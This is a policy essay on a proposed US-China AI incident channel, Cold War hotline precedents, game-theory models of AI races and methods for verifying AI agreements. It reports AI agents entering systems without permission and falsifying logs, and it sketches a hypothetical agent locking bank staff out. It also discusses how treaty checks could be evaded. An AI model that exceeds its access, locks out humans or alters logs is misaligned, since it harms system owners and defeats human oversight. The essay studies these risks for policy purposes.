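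Outside experts disagree about which incidents the channel should cover. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo suggests a low threshold, with a likely trigger being an AI agent that accesses websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would include both accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI.

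In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records, EconoTimes reports. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's system instead, Triolo's threshold would have called for a warning, but Chan's probably would not have.

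Triolo's threshold is better for incidents that cross into the other country, because even a harmless break-in looks like spying to the government that finds it. Chan's threshold is more practical for accidents that stay within one country. Neither government would report every misbehaving agent to its rival, and if one did, the people reading the warnings would soon stop paying attention.

The two governments may also disagree about what kind of harm matters. The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* notes that Beijing also worries about losing control of information. Beijing might therefore consider a flood of AI-written political posts an incident. The governments would avoid this disagreement if they limited the channel to a short list of technical events, such as break-ins, damage to infrastructure and agents that their operators can't stop.

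### A hypothetical incident at a Shanghai bank

Suppose an American software company has an AI agent look for weaknesses in the company's own systems. The agent uses an open-weight Chinese model and runs on a rented server in Virginia. One of the company's customers is a large bank in Shanghai, and a misconfigured connection lets the agent into the bank's payment network. The agent treats the network as part of its task and locks out the bank's staff while it works. Payments stop at 9 p.m. in Shanghai, which is 8 a.m. in Virginia. American and Chinese warships are both exercising near Taiwan that week.

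The Chinese government would probably hear about this before the American one. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure an hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident. By 10 p.m., officials in Beijing know that someone using American internet addresses has broken into a major bank, but not that the intruder is an AI agent or that nobody ordered the attack.

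The evidence would suggest an attack. The intruder works quickly, moves through several systems at once and has altered the bank's logs. Investigators normally treat altered logs as a sign that a human is hiding something. But nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models also falsified logs when they broke into Hugging Face's platform during a safety exercise, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. Officials who didn't know about that case could easily mistake a malfunction for an intelligence operation.

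At 11 a.m. in Virginia, midnight in Shanghai, the software company notices what its agent has done. It stops the agent and calls its lawyers, but it may not call the government. California gives large frontier developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, and from January 2027 New York will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither law would apply here, because the company only downloaded a model that someone else made. Triolo argues that both countries need domestic reporting systems for major AI companies before the channel can work. The bank case suggests that those systems should also cover businesses that run powerful agents.

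Bessent's views on liability could make companies even slower to report. He said OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face incident, "not a bunch of agents". He has a good point, but a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to delay reporting an incident. Congress could deal with this by punishing late reports more heavily than the accidents, or by limiting the use of promptly filed reports as evidence in court.

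Beijing now has to decide whom to ask. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng know each other from the trade talks, but neither could identify the customer who rented a particular server. Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulators. In the bank case, the person on duty in Washington would need to know how to reach the cloud company and have the authority to ask for the customer's name.

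If nobody in Washington answers, Chinese cyber officers might break into the Virginia server to shut the agent down. The server also holds the files of a company that supplies the US Navy. American defenders would then discover a deliberate Chinese intrusion into a military supplier while the two fleets are close together. Each government would have evidence that the other had attacked it, although the first "attack" was a configuration error. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* describes a faster version, in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically and the other mistakes the response for an attack.

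A short first message could prevent most of this. It would give the server's address and the time of the break-in, state that the US government had not ordered it, and promise an update within, say, two hours. It would not have to name the company or explain how anyone trained the model. The message could also admit uncertainty. In a proposal described by BOL News, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants governments to be able to tell each other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last option is useful because a government that waits for certainty will usually warn the other too late.

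Beijing might not believe the message, since a government that had ordered the attack could send the same one. Details that Chinese engineers can check would help. If Washington reports that the company stopped the agent at 11.05, the bank should see traffic from the agent's address end at that time. The rules should also state that a warning is not an admission of legal responsibility, or lawyers in both capitals will want to approve every message.

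The presidents would not need to hear about most such incidents, but Sisson told VOA that they should hear quickly about any that affect the systems that control nuclear weapons or similarly critical infrastructure. A bank payment outage that lasts an evening probably would not meet that threshold, but one that continues into the next morning while ships are near Taiwan might.

### What earlier channels showed

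The AI channel is supposed to do several jobs that Cold War agreements handled separately. The best known of those agreements created the Washington-Moscow hotline in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its messages home by commercial telegraph. The ambassador later recalled hoping that the courier would not stop on the way to chat with a girl, according to *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Homeland Security Newswire's summary of an argument by Christian Ruhl.

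The hotline carried text between teleprinters, so each side had a written message to translate and check. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, by mistake. President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. An AI channel would similarly let each side explain something that looks like an attack before the other side reacts. The hotline could not change a decision that Moscow had already made. President Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, but Soviet troops stayed for nine years.

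The 1963 agreement did not require either government to send anything, but the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 requires each side to immediately notify the other of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could lead to nuclear war. It also covers unidentified objects on missile-warning systems and signs of interference with those systems. Ruhl recommends both agreements as models for AI, partly because governments could copy them without first settling the dispute over chips. The 1971 text is the more useful model because the US and China have already agreed to have a line and now need to decide when they must use it.

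The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with less dramatic events. American and Soviet warships had been following each other closely, and some had collided. The two navies agreed to keep their distance, use common signals and stop simulating attacks on each other's ships. Naval officers met every year to review recent incidents, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The agreement didn't end deliberate harassment, and in 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, but the officers had a regular place to discuss it. AI testers could review minor incidents at a similar yearly meeting, and the testers would already know one another when something serious happened.

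China's record with such lines is worse. Beijing suspended its military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. In February 2023, just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, Beijing refused Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart. It later said Washington had not created a "proper atmosphere" for talking. The governments agreed to restore the military line that November but have used it little since.

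In both cases, communication failed because Beijing refused to talk as a way of showing its anger, not because of the equipment. Chinese officials have also long suspected that a reliable emergency line would encourage the United States to take more risks with its ships and aircraft near China.

### The military working group

The two militaries are working on a separate channel. Their new working group on crisis communication and prevention held its first meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. UA.News, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Cynthia Karras, who is responsible for China, Taiwan and Mongolia in the Pentagon's policy office, led the American side. Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the Chinese military's international cooperation office led the Chinese side.

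The Pentagon said they discussed additional channels for managing a crisis and ways to exchange information quickly, but it gave no details of any agreement. The meeting followed the September promise to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Contacts between commanders have also been recovering. In August, General Yang Zhibin, whose command faces Taiwan, met Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, for the first in-person talks at that level in two years.

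The account of the November meeting does not mention AI. Jiang wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. A separate line makes sense for an incident involving a drone or a warning system, because Treasury officials would know nothing about either. But an incident like the one in Shanghai would need both lines. Civilian staff could find out that a software company was to blame, while naval commanders decided how to respond to the apparent attack. Each country therefore needs a rule requiring the office that receives an AI warning to pass it on to the military at once.

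### What would a government share?

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced a discovery that shows how hard it would be to decide what to disclose. While testing unreleased models, each company found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they told the US government first. They have not named the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers.

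Washington briefed at least one ally, Britain, whose cybersecurity agency then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). There is no public sign that Washington or the companies told China before the announcement.

This doesn't mean Washington broke its September promise. The channel may not be open yet, and a laboratory discovery is not obviously an incident, since no agent escaped and nobody attacked anyone. But Beijing would want to know about it, because Chinese banks and websites also use international encryption standards. Beijing requires its own algorithms in many sensitive systems, and it is not publicly known whether the weaknesses affect those algorithms too.

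Washington had several options, and each had a cost.

| What Washington tells Beijing | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Potential attackers learn nothing, and American spies keep any advantage | Chinese systems stay exposed for longer, and Beijing has less reason to report its own discoveries |
| That weaknesses exist and networks should change their encryption sooner | Chinese banks can start preparing | Chinese researchers learn that there is something to find |
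| Which algorithms are affected | Chinese engineers can replace the most exposed systems first | Anyone who wants to rediscover the attack has a much smaller search |
| How the attack works | Beijing can check the claim | Beijing gets a method of attack before American networks have changed their encryption |

A general warning shortly before the announcement looks like the best choice. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) publicly urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the new standards, so Chinese experts already had reason to suspect a problem. Giving Beijing the companies' statement a day early would have revealed little more and shown that the channel could be used to share bad news.

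Sharing the method now would be reckless because American networks need time to change their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027. But the method may not stay secret that long. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If a Chinese developer finds the same weaknesses next spring, the US government will want to be told, but its case for asking will be weak if it kept quiet in December.

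Trump would probably say very little, because he is reluctant to open American AI up to China. Chinese rules would also restrict what DeepSeek could share if it made such a discovery. Since 2021 they have barred people from giving details of unpublished software flaws to foreigners, except to the company that makes the product. DeepSeek might therefore have to tell its own government and let officials decide whether to warn Washington.

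Chan suggested to EconoTimes that cooperation might start with limited, non-sensitive technical information. The channel could require each government to send a short warning and let it choose whether to add details. Triolo thinks the channel could still be useful when relations are tense, but that its survival would depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information. China would be unlikely to send another warning if Washington published one to embarrass Moonshot.

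### Will anyone answer in a crisis?

Sceptics can reasonably object that such channels fail when governments need them most. Beijing closed or ignored military lines during its disputes over Pelosi's visit and the balloon, and an AI incident during a confrontation over Taiwan would be much worse than either. BOL News reports that experts doubt the existing military line could keep up with a fast-moving crisis. A channel might also do harm if officials relied on it and took silence as proof that the other side was attacking.

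The record supports this objection, but the two failures involved acts that both sides knew were deliberate. Pelosi chose to go to Taiwan, and Biden ordered the air force to shoot down the balloon. Beijing knew who was responsible and wanted to show its displeasure. When a bank stops working and nobody knows why, Beijing has a stronger reason to read a message from Washington, because Beijing might learn from it whether China is under attack.

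Good design could also make the channel harder to switch off. A written warning is effective once a duty officer reads it, even if the government refuses to reply, whereas Austin needed someone to take his call. American and Soviet operators tested their hotline every hour, which kept it staffed and revealed faults. The United States and China could do the same and also use the channel for minor incidents, so that sending a message would not in itself suggest a crisis. They could agree in advance to keep it open during disputes, though Beijing could break that promise.

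The channel also requires few political concessions from either side. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, has warned that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). But exchanging warnings doesn't create a regulator or limit what any company may build. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows, but even he thinks dialogue can help both governments understand the risks.

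A channel would not stop a government that had decided to attack, and a dishonest government could use it to lie. It would help only with accidents and attacks by third parties, and only if the government sending the warning knew about them in time. In the Shanghai example, payments had been down for three hours before even the American company knew what had happened. If Washington had no way of learning this from the company, it would have had no warning to send.

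## Could the two rivals keep to limits on AI?

Washington and Beijing could use a channel for reporting AI incidents without trusting each other much, because a country gives up little by sending a warning. Limits on what they may build are harder to keep, because a country that secretly ignored them might get ahead. Compliance would depend on how much each side could gain by cheating, how likely the other was to notice, and how the other would respond.

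### Two versions of the race

Suppose each government can either race or hold back. The first number in each cell is America's payoff and the second is China's. Higher is better, and the scale is arbitrary.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 2, though each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

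*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, treats races for AI capability this way. In one scenario, about autonomous weapons, a country's worst outcome is to accept limits while its rival secretly builds better drone swarms.

The table assumes that the winner can control what it builds. If racing by one or both countries instead has a 40% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves both with nothing, every payoff that involves racing falls by 40%.

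| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| US races | 2.4, 0.6 | 1.2, 1.2 |

The United States now does better by holding back if China does too, with a payoff of 3 instead of 2.4, but racing is still the better reply if China races. This is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but are each tempted to chase a hare alone. With these payoffs, the game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of disaster passes 25%.

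Even in a stag hunt, restraint takes some trust. In the second table, each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. At exactly 50%, both choices have an expected payoff of 1.8.

A government has more reason to keep to limits on AI if it believes that the winner of a race might lose control of its own system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes this loss of control as a less familiar danger of an arms race and a crucial one for policymakers to recognise. A government that worries only about what its rival would do with advanced AI has a reason to race harder.

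A stronger belief that a race would lead to disaster would make restraint the best choice whatever the other side did. If the chance of disaster were more than 70% when both countries raced and 40% when only one did, each would do better to stop even if the other continued. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues more generally that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

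Neither government talks as if it believed this. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and Beijing dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as fearmongering. But Singer expects that China's position could change if its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models, in Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*

### How competition erodes precautions

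Governments and developers usually have to decide how cautious they can be without falling too far behind, and rarely face a simple choice between racing and stopping. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is *c − s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

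A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team cuts its precautions until the extra chance of winning no longer justifies the extra danger. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or full safety if *µ* is at least *en*. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams with *µ* = 1. The numbers illustrate the equations and are not estimates of the real danger.

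| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

Less hostility makes the race safer in every row, but more competitors usually make it more dangerous. With five bitter enemies instead of two, the 50% in the first row rises to 80%. The number of competitors matters for the United States and China because each has several developers competing at home as well as abroad.

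Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has more reason to gamble. The two countries can't return to that ignorance, since public benchmarks already show roughly where they stand. Their realistic choice is between the last two rows, where openness helps if the rivalry is moderate and makes no difference if it is bitter. At higher values of *µ*, when skill matters more than risk-taking, openness can make things slightly worse for bitter rivals.

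When every team knows how far along the others are, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3, the safety level is 30% if the teams are bitter enemies (*e* = 1) and 60% if *e* is 0.5. A larger lead or better relations can therefore let the leader take more precautions.

The model has one race and one winner, and no team can inspect another or punish it. An agreement would change that.

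### When does cheating pay?

Suppose a government that secretly breaks a limit gains *G* if nobody notices and loses *L* if the other side catches it. Let *d* be the chance of detection. The expected result of cheating is (1 − *d*)*G* − *dL*, while keeping the agreement gives 0. Cheating therefore pays only if:

(1 − *d*)*G* > *dL*, or *d* < *G*/(*G* + *L*)

If *G* is 10 and *L* is 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 20%. An inspection system that caught just over one violation in five would deter cheating.

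Inspection must be much better when cheating would gain more. If cheating gained 160 and the penalty stayed at 40, the threshold would be 80%. A government might value a secret project that highly if it could produce a system able to dominate its rival. It would gain far less by secretly letting chatbots help amateurs make biological weapons, so a ban on such help should be easier to keep. A government that feared losing control of its own system would also value winning less.

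The penalty for breaking the limits has to be believable. Trade restrictions also hurt the country that imposes them, and both countries can use them to do serious damage. Kyle Chan of Brookings says Washington has to be careful because American data centres rely on Chinese parts and Beijing can restrict supplies of rare earths, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. The most believable penalty may be that the other country stops complying too.

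False alarms weaken deterrence. If an honest government has a chance *f* of being penalized anyway, the threshold rises to (*G* + *fL*)/(*G* + *L*). With the first set of numbers and a 10% chance of a false alarm, the threshold rises from 20% to 28%.

Long projects are easier to deter than short ones. If inspectors have a 10% chance of noticing a secret training run each month, a one-month run stays below the 20% threshold. Over three months the chance rises to 27%, and cheating is no longer worthwhile. But inspectors have to notice before the project finishes, because a penalty may come too late to matter once a country has the system it wanted.

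### What can inspectors see?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work of checking an agreement into three tasks. Inspectors must make sure that known data centres follow the rules, that new chips go only to known data centres, and that no large stock of chips is hidden elsewhere.

#### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. An agreement could require a record of every chip from the factory to its data centre. China would also have to declare the chips its own factories produce.

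Older chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It identified the buildings that house just 15% of the total, but it looked only for large sites. Governments with access to sales records and spies could do better.

Satellites can reliably identify data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, by their cooling equipment. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings of that size to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tracking the chips themselves rather than relying on finding rogue data centres.

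A government could also try to hide its chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether heat, sound or visual surveillance would reveal a data centre hidden underwater. It notes that nobody knows whether underwater data centres could be large enough to train frontier models.

#### Checking what the chips do

A known data centre can still be used to break the rules. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras can confirm how many chips are there and whether they are switched on, but a chip training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions.

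Inspectors could find out more by repeating small parts of the work. The developer would declare a training run and save copies of the model along the way. Inspectors would choose a few stretches at random, rerun them on computers that both countries trusted, and see whether they got the same results. They would then use power meters to check whether the declared work accounted for everything the chips had done. If a developer ran 10,000 chips at full load for 60 days but declared work for only 8,000 of them, 120,000 chip-days would be undeclared.

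*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks, so that if a country evaded one, another might still catch it. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. The table combines these with chip tracking, inspection and satellites.

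| Method | What it can reveal | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Where new chips go | Misses chips sold before tracking began | Feasible now, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, because few companies make the parts |
| Satellites | Large data centres | Unreliable below about 10 megawatts, and can't show what the chips are doing | In use |
| Inspectors and cameras | The number of chips and whether they are on | Need other tools to check what the chips are doing | Possible once both governments allow access |
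| Power meters and reruns | Whether declared work explains the chips' total use | A developer may fake data or code | Needs research, sensors and computers that both sides trust |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The best versions need redesigned hardware | Needs development |
| On-chip mechanisms | A detailed record of the chips' work | Neither side may trust the manufacturer | Some security features are common, but cheats could probably get around them |
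| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false declarations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Could start soonest |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and plans | Hard to prove to others without exposing sources | In use |

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually be confident in a verification system, but cheaters could probably get around its technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Singer similarly calls the science of verification "nascent".

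On-chip checks would be especially awkward for these two countries. Beijing reportedly already fears hidden vulnerabilities in American chips, so it would be unlikely to welcome an Nvidia chip that recorded Chinese training runs for foreign inspectors. Devices that both countries had examined and then attached to existing chips might be easier to accept.

Relying on whistleblowers takes less technology than other ways of checking compliance, but the whistleblowers need a lot of courage. An engineer at a secret Chinese project might need official permission to leave the country, and an American engineer could face prosecution for revealing classified work. An agreement could let staff report privately to a small body with narrow powers, though each government would have to protect people who exposed its violations.

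American companies could test some of these ideas at home. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised to give outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators could check how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Beijing would have little reason to rely on their findings unless it trusted them or could send its own evaluators.

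A ban on certain kinds of research would be harder to check than a limit on training, because researchers can develop an idea without using many chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such a ban, with separate groups for covert projects and for organisations that a government has declared.

### Small training runs and downloaded models

Most of these methods depend on a project being large. Baker and colleagues cover projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. A project in an ordinary office building needs fewer staff and less power, so it leaves fewer traces for satellites or informants.

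Dangerous projects may also need fewer chips as developers learn to train models more efficiently. Suppose training a model with a forbidden ability takes 10,000 chips this year and the number halves every year. In three years it would take 1,250, far too few for a satellite to find reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other parts of an agreement do. Factories could still record where new chips went, but inspectors would have to watch many more owners.

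Distillation makes the problem worse, because a developer could use a large, declared model to train a capable smaller one without exceeding the limit.

Inspectors would struggle to detect changes to open-weight models after release. They might see Moonshot train the next Kimi on thousands of chips, but anyone could later modify the published weights with only a few machines. That work would not show up in a count of new chips or in the power use of a large data centre.

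An agreement could still reduce this danger by requiring tests before release, though a cheap new way to improve an old model could make its earlier test results misleading.

### What would cooperation give away?

Both countries would also have to decide how much to reveal. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses the risks of cooperation in four areas, including protocols (agreed procedures and definitions) and infrastructure (shared computers or software).

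| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Creates a chance for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Research on verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

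These are the researchers' judgements, and they do not cover the benefits. The reasoning still helps to rank the forms of cooperation the US and China might consider.

Agreeing on shared terms comes first because it mostly means writing down what both sides already know. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a common definition of an AI incident, which the new channel needs anyway. The two governments could agree on one without either having to describe an unreleased model.

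Research on verification could come next. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to check limits on nuclear tests, which helped their arms control talks. American and Chinese engineers could likewise try to defeat a power sensor or a network tap before their governments agree to any limit. Either side might hide a back door in the design, but publishing the design and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw could reduce that risk.

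Sharing testing methods would reveal more, although Bessent has said he expects the two countries to exchange them. Good testers try to bring out everything a model can do, and the techniques they use may also make the model more useful. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some reasoning models. A test for biological weapons could also reveal which methods American experts consider most dangerous. The two countries could start with less sensitive tests, such as tests of whether a model invents false information or obeys an order to stop.

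The two countries could also agree in advance on what a test may reveal. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over one another's territory with sensors of a fixed resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft first or provide its own. For AI, Chinese engineers might run an agreed test on a Chinese computer and give American officials only the score.

Promising to have humans take part in major military decisions, under a rule such as the one Bessent described after Shenzhen, would reveal almost nothing to the other side. Checking compliance would reveal more than any of the other measures, because inspectors would need to see how command software works in wartime, and neither military is likely to allow that. With almost no chance of detection, the promise will hold only if each military wants humans in charge anyway. That seems likely for nuclear weapons but less so for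 drones, where a few seconds may decide who wins.

A cap on training would require the most intrusive checks on AI companies. Each government would have to declare where its chips were and prove what they were being used for. Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors might also learn about a site's hardware and security. Tools that confirm a claim without exposing the model could reduce this risk, but many do not exist yet.

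### Four strategies

#### A halt to superintelligence

Supporters of a halt believe that nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than humans, so its builder would be in danger too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs and track AI chips. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose, and that the United States could preserve a general technological advantage without racing.

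If the danger is as great as they think, a halt is the right answer. But it would need better inspection than any other proposal, because a government that disagreed about the danger would see a huge advantage in cheating. The cap would also have to fall as training became more efficient, and inspectors would eventually have to look for quite small groups of chips.

The 2025 proposal partly answers the problem of secrecy. Countries would probably sign such an agreement only if many people were worried about AI, and worried people are more likely to report a violation. There is some evidence of that worry in the United States, where nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies signed a statement calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Chinese employees don't seem to have issued a comparable statement.

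#### Deterrence

The best-known proposal for deterrence is Superintelligence Strategy, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They argue that a country would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let it win lasting dominance. The sabotage might begin with cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres. Knowing this, neither side would seek dominance. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

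Deterrence needs no treaty and little trust, and it raises the penalty for a secret project. But a country has to find a rival's project before it can sabotage it, and small or hidden ones are the hardest to find. It also has to judge correctly when the rival is getting too close, and gradual improvement in a model is much harder to recognize than a nuclear launch. A mistaken attack on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

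#### Narrow agreements

A narrow agreement would address dangers that neither country wants without limiting the rest of their competition. Writing in Townhall on the first day of the Beijing summit in May, Mark Beall called for a single sentence acknowledging shared AI risk and an official on each side empowered to build practical cooperation. Trump and Xi have since agreed to more than that on paper, but neither government has publicly named a technical counterpart.

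Amodei suggests first requiring tests before powerful models are released and banning AI help with biological weapons, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A later agreement might set a "speed limit" on AI systems that help build their successors. He thinks a full global pause is unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

These first steps suit two rivals because neither would gain much by cheating. Critics can fairly object that narrow agreements leave the AI race unchanged, and that governments might mistake a few easy successes for safety. The objection is weaker if the two countries meanwhile develop the inspection methods they would need for a wider limit.

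#### An American lead first

Trump wants the United States to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Amodei disagrees with him about slowing down but also wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV. Amodei thinks a wider gap over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends a longer American lead, along with more money for verification technology and preparation for diplomacy.

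The race model offers some support for the view that a larger American lead would make AI safer, since a leader with a larger margin can take more precautions without falling behind. But a company under pressure from American rivals may use the margin to get further ahead instead. Measures that extend the lead, such as chip controls, also increase hostility, which reduces how much safety a lead of any given size can provide.

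China may not accept a deal that keeps it behind. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will never agree to permanent second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries. Their earlier *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) argued that China's recent advances made collaboration the rational American response. A lead of about three months among public models is a weak basis for a strategy that takes three to five years.

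Narrow agreements seem the most practical place to start, mainly because the tools for checking compliance with a larger limit aren't ready. Narrow agreements would also leave each country free to change course. If an accident convinced both governments that they could lose control of their own systems, a halt would become easier to negotiate, and engineers who had already tested inspection methods together could save months.

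### The Paris Call and the United Nations

Other countries are trying to set rules without waiting for the United States and China. On 9 November 2026, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. So did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face and France's Mistral, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). The signatories promise to take a common approach to evaluating advanced models, set clear responsibilities for everyone involved, and share more information and early warnings.

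Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that developers are to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory would list non-sensitive results. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

The United States, China, Google, Meta and the leading Chinese developers have not signed the Paris Call, so it can't limit the race between the two countries. It could still produce tests that both governments later use. New signatories can join, and a Chinese company that did would have to make the same disclosure promises as OpenAI. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, also took part in the meeting and plans to make AI a priority in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20, which includes both rivals.

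In Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" with independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He also called for action against weapons that make decisions by themselves, The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports.

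Guterres suggested starting with shared safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum requirements for independent oversight, according to Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*. A UN body could eventually provide inspectors who worked for neither rival. Beijing has long wanted the UN to lead on AI, but it has not said it would let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. Trump has rejected any global mechanism to control AI. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade both Beijing and Trump.
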